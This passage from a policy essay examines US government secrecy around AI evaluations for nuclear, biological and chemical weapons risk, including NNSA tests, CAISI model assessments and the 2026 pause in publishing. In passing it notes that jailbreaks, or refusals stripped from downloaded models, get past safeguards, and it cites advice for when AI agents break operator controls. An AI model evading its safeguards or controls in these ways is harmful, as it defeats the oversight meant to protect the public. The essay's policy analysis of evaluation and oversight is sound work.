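| Energy's nuclear tests and results | Yes | Withheld, apart from a general description | NNSA officials told Congress about the tests; Anthropic confirmed them but not the findings |
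| Energy's biological tests | At least one study | Public | Los Alamos researchers published their study of novices |
| Energy's chemical tests | Unknown | No public record | The Department of Energy mentions red-teaming on weapons of mass destruction, but no chemical test |
| Homeland Security's CBRN report (April 2024) | Yes | Public since June 2024 | The full 24-page text |
| A classified annex to that report | Unknown | No public record | No known official statement mentions one |
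| Energy's separate classified report on nuclear and radiological threats | Energy was preparing it in 2024 | No public record that Energy finished it | Mary Ellen Callahan described it in an interview |
| Roadmap for classified biological and chemical tests (May 2025) | Unknown | No public record | NSM-25 required it; no agency has announced it |
| First yearly assessments for the President (July 2025) | Unknown | No public record | NSM-25 required them from Energy and Commerce |
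| Second yearly assessments (July 2026) | Probably not | Probably unfinished | Trump ended the duty about six weeks before they were due |
| Commerce's rule on company reports | Only as a proposal | Apparently unfinished | Commerce published the proposal in September 2024; no final rule is known |

Most of the gaps in the public record come from NSM-25. The White House did not ask for public versions of the roadmap or the yearly assessments, so their absence from the public record is poor evidence of either a cover-up or neglect.

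It is more surprising that the Department of Energy has published so little about its testing, because it says that red-teaming results help developers, academics and policymakers understand AI models, and that it has published more than three million research items. The Los Alamos study is the department's only known published result on how much a model might help with weapons-related work.

### Nuclear secrets and biological knowledge

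The legal case for secrecy is strongest for nuclear weapons. NNSA's tests may use Restricted Data, which the Atomic Energy Act protects. Before an official can publish a test question containing Restricted Data, the government must determine that publication would not pose an undue risk to the country's defense and security.

The answers raise the same problem, since a correct weapon design from a chatbot could be Restricted Data. Grading the answers adds information too. If five ideas are circulating on the internet and a weapons expert marks one correct, that mark may be more sensitive than anything the model wrote.

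But the Act protects information about weapons and nuclear materials, so a model's name, the date of the test and the number of questions would not normally be Restricted Data. Some performance figures can also be public, since Anthropic has published the accuracy of the nuclear classifier it developed with NNSA. The Act is a good reason to withhold the test questions, but it only weakly supports withholding nearly all the other details.

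Most knowledge about pathogens, by contrast, is in journals and textbooks, and no equivalent statute makes it secret from the start. An official has to decide to classify it. Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in 2009 and which was still in force when Biden signed Order 14110, limited what officials could classify. The information had to be owned, produced or controlled by the government and fall into a listed category, such as the development of weapons of mass destruction. Officials could not classify basic research unless it was clearly related to national security, or classify anything to hide a mistake.

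Under these rules the government could not sensibly classify LAB-Bench, the public question set that AISI used in 2024. It could classify questions that its own experts wrote using intelligence about a terrorist group's failures. It could also classify a compilation of public facts if the combination revealed something new. For example, government biologists might arrange 200 facts from published papers by the steps at which untrained people usually fail, and that arrangement might help an attacker more than any one of the papers.

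In NSM-25, the White House relied partly on persuasion. It told the National Science Foundation to try to bring universities and scientific publishers together to write voluntary standards for publishing biological and chemical models and data that someone could misuse. Voluntary standards suit this field because most of the knowledge is outside government.

Chemical weapons are legally closer to biological weapons than to nuclear ones. The treaty that bans them publicly lists the main agents and their ingredients, so the sensitive information is mostly practical detail. Radiological weapons are a mixed case. A lot of information about radioactive sources in hospitals and industry is public, but other rules may protect details of how their owners guard them.

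### Company secrets, spoiled tests and advice to attackers

Another reason for secrecy, which applies to every kind of weapon, is to protect developers' confidential information. When the government tests an unreleased model, it may learn when the company plans to release it, how its filters work and how it compares with rivals. Freedom-of-information law lets agencies withhold confidential business information.

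A company could also stop volunteering its models if it expected an embarrassing public report. That risk looks manageable, because the Commerce Department's center published unflattering results from the 2024 tests, and Anthropic and OpenAI still have agreements with it.

Secrecy also keeps a test's questions from leaking into later models' training data and spoiling the scores. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) contains a suggestive example from software engineering. On a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, scored 75% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On a set that CAISI had written and kept private, they scored 42% and 78%.

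The two sets test different skills, so leaked questions may explain only part of the difference. The example still supports keeping some questions private. But the center published its scores without revealing the questions, so the example isn't a reason to keep scores private.

The last worry is that attackers could use published results to choose a model. The risk depends on what they could find out on their own. Anyone can learn in an afternoon whether a model refuses a question, and the company Gray Swan already publishes how often attempts to get past safeguards succeed. A novice would find it much harder to tell whether the answers are correct, so a model's accuracy on dangerous tasks is more sensitive information than its refusal rate.

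The Commerce Department's center, CAISI, seems to have made a similar distinction. It tested GLM-5.2 on biology with a private set of sensitive questions. CAISI says the test "assesses compliance and detail, not accuracy", so readers learn how willing the model is to answer but not whether its answers would work.

### Traces of the hidden tests

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards. These cards confirm that government tests took place but give few of the results.

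In the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, Anthropic said that it relied on NNSA to evaluate nuclear and radiological risks and did not publish the results. NNSA gave even Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance, in order to protect sensitive information. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, reported that Commerce's center and its British counterpart had tested the model's biological and chemical capabilities, but gave no scores from those tests.

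Anthropic's account helps interpret the table because it shows that NNSA's work continued after the pilot ended in February 2025. Anthropic does not say there whether a model passed or what passing would mean. A company can also choose what to mention, so a card that omits a government test is weak evidence that none took place.

For its report on GLM-5.2, the center also ran capability tests on Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 for comparison, with some of their safeguards switched off. According to the report, the public versions have these safeguards enabled, so Anthropic and OpenAI presumably gave the center special access. The table shows how much more the center published about hacking than about weapons.

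| Subject | Published results on capability | Published results on safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Scores on two benchmarks, compared with American models | Responses to 30 malicious requests and 10 longer tasks |
| Biology | None specific to weapons | Willingness to answer, and level of detail, on a private set of unstated size |
| Chemistry | None specific to weapons | None |
| Nuclear and radiological | None | None |

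General science tests in the report include some biology and chemistry questions, but they measure academic knowledge and reasoning.

On the sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 complied less often than other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones, and in more detail. Public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But users can remove a downloaded model's refusals, so CAISI treats the results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse it.

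The missing capability scores probably exist for at least some models. In slides presented in March 2026, NIST listed assessing dual-use chemical and biological capabilities as part of the center's national security work. The center may not have run those tests on GLM-5.2, but it has done dozens of evaluations and probably ran them in some.

### The tightening of 2026

The government became more secretive in the spring and summer of 2026. In May, the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the center's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

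On 9 June, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the center to pause its public reports on models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* says the pause was meant to last while the administration implemented the order. It came amid concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials who gave the instruction. The center was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

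A short pause in publishing would be reasonable while officials decided which results to classify, but this one had no announced end date. In November, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News still described the center as having "stopped publishing its research".

That description is too broad. NIST's list of the center's publications includes later assessments of the Chinese models GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. The GLM-5.2 report came out on 17 July. NIST published detailed hacking results from the Kimi K3 assessment, a joint project with the British institute. They include the model's score of 32% on a test of writing software exploits and the number of tasks on which it reached each stage of an attack.

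Since June, as far as the list shows, the center has published no report devoted to an American model. The last one listed is the joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1 before its release, from December 2024. For American models, the instruction may have made official a lack of such reports that had already lasted about eighteen months.

The fear of advising attackers does not explain this pattern well. Z.ai cannot recall downloaded copies of GLM-5.2, so a warning about its weak safeguards cannot get those copies fixed. An American company could fix a closed model before the center published anything. One could argue that attackers would gain more from results about the best American models, which are more capable. But competition seems to explain the pattern at least as well, since critical reports on Chinese models help American companies and the AI Action Plan had asked for evaluations of Chinese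 models.

Members of both parties objected. In a letter of 30 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the center publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Lutnick to justify the blocking of reports and the removal of material about the testing agreements. Both cited press reports for their accounts of what had happened.

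The administration has been even more secretive about the testing framework under Executive Order 14409. On 5 August, two days after news that officials had finished the framework, Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) described the White House and AI companies as working on "secret safety measures". The White House had still not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

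The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for records on the AI evaluation framework, Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The government soon handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, received copies and thought they revealed the framework only "very partly". In early November, the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

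For weapons testing, the main drawback of secrecy is that outsiders cannot confirm what the framework covers. The order and officials' public remarks concern hacking. Outside biologists cannot point out flaws in any biological test the framework includes, and if it includes none, Congress and the public may wrongly assume that someone is checking for biological risk. The White House could settle this by publishing the list of subjects, which would not reveal any questions or scores.

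The government has continued to publish advice on methods. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced draft guidance on uplift studies on 24 November, with comments open until 22 February 2027. The guidance is useful for designing studies, but it does not show how models performed in the government's own tests. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) recommends that developers notify the government and share information publicly when an AI agent breaks its operator's controls. Those incidents differ from weapons tests, but the advice is in some tension with the government's refusal to release its own framework.

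### What publication would add

The public tests show why outside checking is worthwhile. Because the researchers published their methods, readers can spot the small groups in the Los Alamos study and the overly strict marking in AISI's test of o1. Outsiders can't look for similar faults in NNSA's tests of Claude.

In a Federation of American Scientists essay, Mingyan Liu objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" without verifiable evidence. The objection has some force for weapons tests, because the few people who can judge them often work for the agencies that run them. Competent insiders will catch many errors but are less likely to question assumptions they all share.

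Publication also helps with accountability, because a yearly list of completed tests would show when an agency had quietly dropped one.

Secrecy can also keep a warning from people who could act on it. A supplier of synthetic DNA might tighten its checks if it knew that models had gotten better at disguising dangerous sequences. Other developers might test for the same weakness. Budd gives an example from computer security, where the center's published research on flaws in DeepSeek's models helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

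The Associated Press report on ABC News compares AI testing with car safety testing, in which a federal agency crashes cars and shares the data with the public. The comparison holds for accountability but not for misuse, because a detailed account of a model's success with a pathogen might help someone use a pathogen, while a poor crash rating does not help anyone cause a crash.

### How far the case for secrecy goes

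When officials are unsure whether a detail is dangerous, it makes sense to wait, because they can publish a result later but cannot take it back. This argument is strongest for detailed biological results, where the possible harm is very large and the boundary between helpful and dangerous knowledge is unclear. It supports delay better than permanent secrecy, since a result about a model that nobody uses any more may be of little help to an attacker.

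If the center published reassuring results for nine models and nothing about a tenth, an attacker might guess that the tenth model's results were worrying. The center could reduce this risk by publishing on a fixed schedule, or by describing its tests without naming the models.

Secrecy about biological tests could also lead a foreign government to mistake them for offensive work, a risk NSM-25 had warned of. Some openness about the tests' purpose and limits would therefore serve national security as well as the public.

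On balance, the government has good reason to withhold nuclear questions, answer keys and transcripts, as well as biological and chemical results that would show an attacker which steps a model can solve. It has much weaker reasons to withhold a test's existence, date, general subject and grading method. The administration has not explained why it withholds so much of that information, and the White House's July 2024 announcement shows that officials can confirm that agencies have finished an assignment without revealing any technical content.

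### Between full publication and silence

The simplest compromise is an unclassified summary that would let readers tell whether a test was serious. Suppose NNSA asks a new model 300 questions and finds that 12 of the answers would give real help to a weapons program. The summary could include the month, the number of questions and graders, and whether the model's safeguards were on. It could also include whether the graders compared the answers with what a person could find online, and whether the developer had fixed the problem. It would leave out the topics of the 12 answers, and could also leave out how many there were.

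Redaction is less safe than it used to be. In NSM-25, the White House told national security agencies to consider how AI might affect declassification decisions, because AI systems had drawn previously inaccessible insights from redacted data. Several summaries that look harmless might together reveal what each left out. Writing a short summary from scratch would be safer than blacking out parts of a secret report.

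Delaying publication would help with closed models. Researchers who find a flaw in software commonly tell the maker first and publish after a fixed period, often 90 days. Commerce's center could do the same with a jailbreak that gets weapons advice out of a model. This would work less well for an open-weight model, because people who already have copies can keep using the old version.

Congress could receive the results that are withheld from the public, since its committees already handle classified material. Lawmakers could also ask whether agencies had completed the roadmap and the yearly assessments. Under NSM-25, agencies were to send those documents to the White House, with no instruction to copy Congress, so guaranteeing Congress access would probably require a statute. Briefings would improve accountability more than they would improve the tests, since few members or staff can judge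 whether a question about a pathogen is well designed.

Outside reviewers with security clearances could judge the tests. The government already has similar arrangements. Los Alamos and Livermore review each other's nuclear weapons work, and the National Academies sometimes carry out classified studies. A small panel could read the questions, regrade a sample of answers and publish a short verdict on the method. NSM-25 asked the Department of Energy and AISI whether their methods were adequate, but each was judging its own work and reporting only to the President and other officials.

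Few people have the necessary expertise and clearances, and many of them have worked for the laboratories they would review. A panel could partly correct for this by including a specialist in measurement who has never worked on weapons. That person could spot many faults in a test, such as a missing comparison group or too few questions, without knowing how weapons work.

Developers need a different kind of access, because engineers who receive only general metrics from NNSA may know that a model has a problem but not which answers to block. A few cleared employees could see the details, or NNSA could write a list of warning signs that it can lawfully share, as it did for the classifier. Either way, the developer could improve its safeguards without the questions becoming public.
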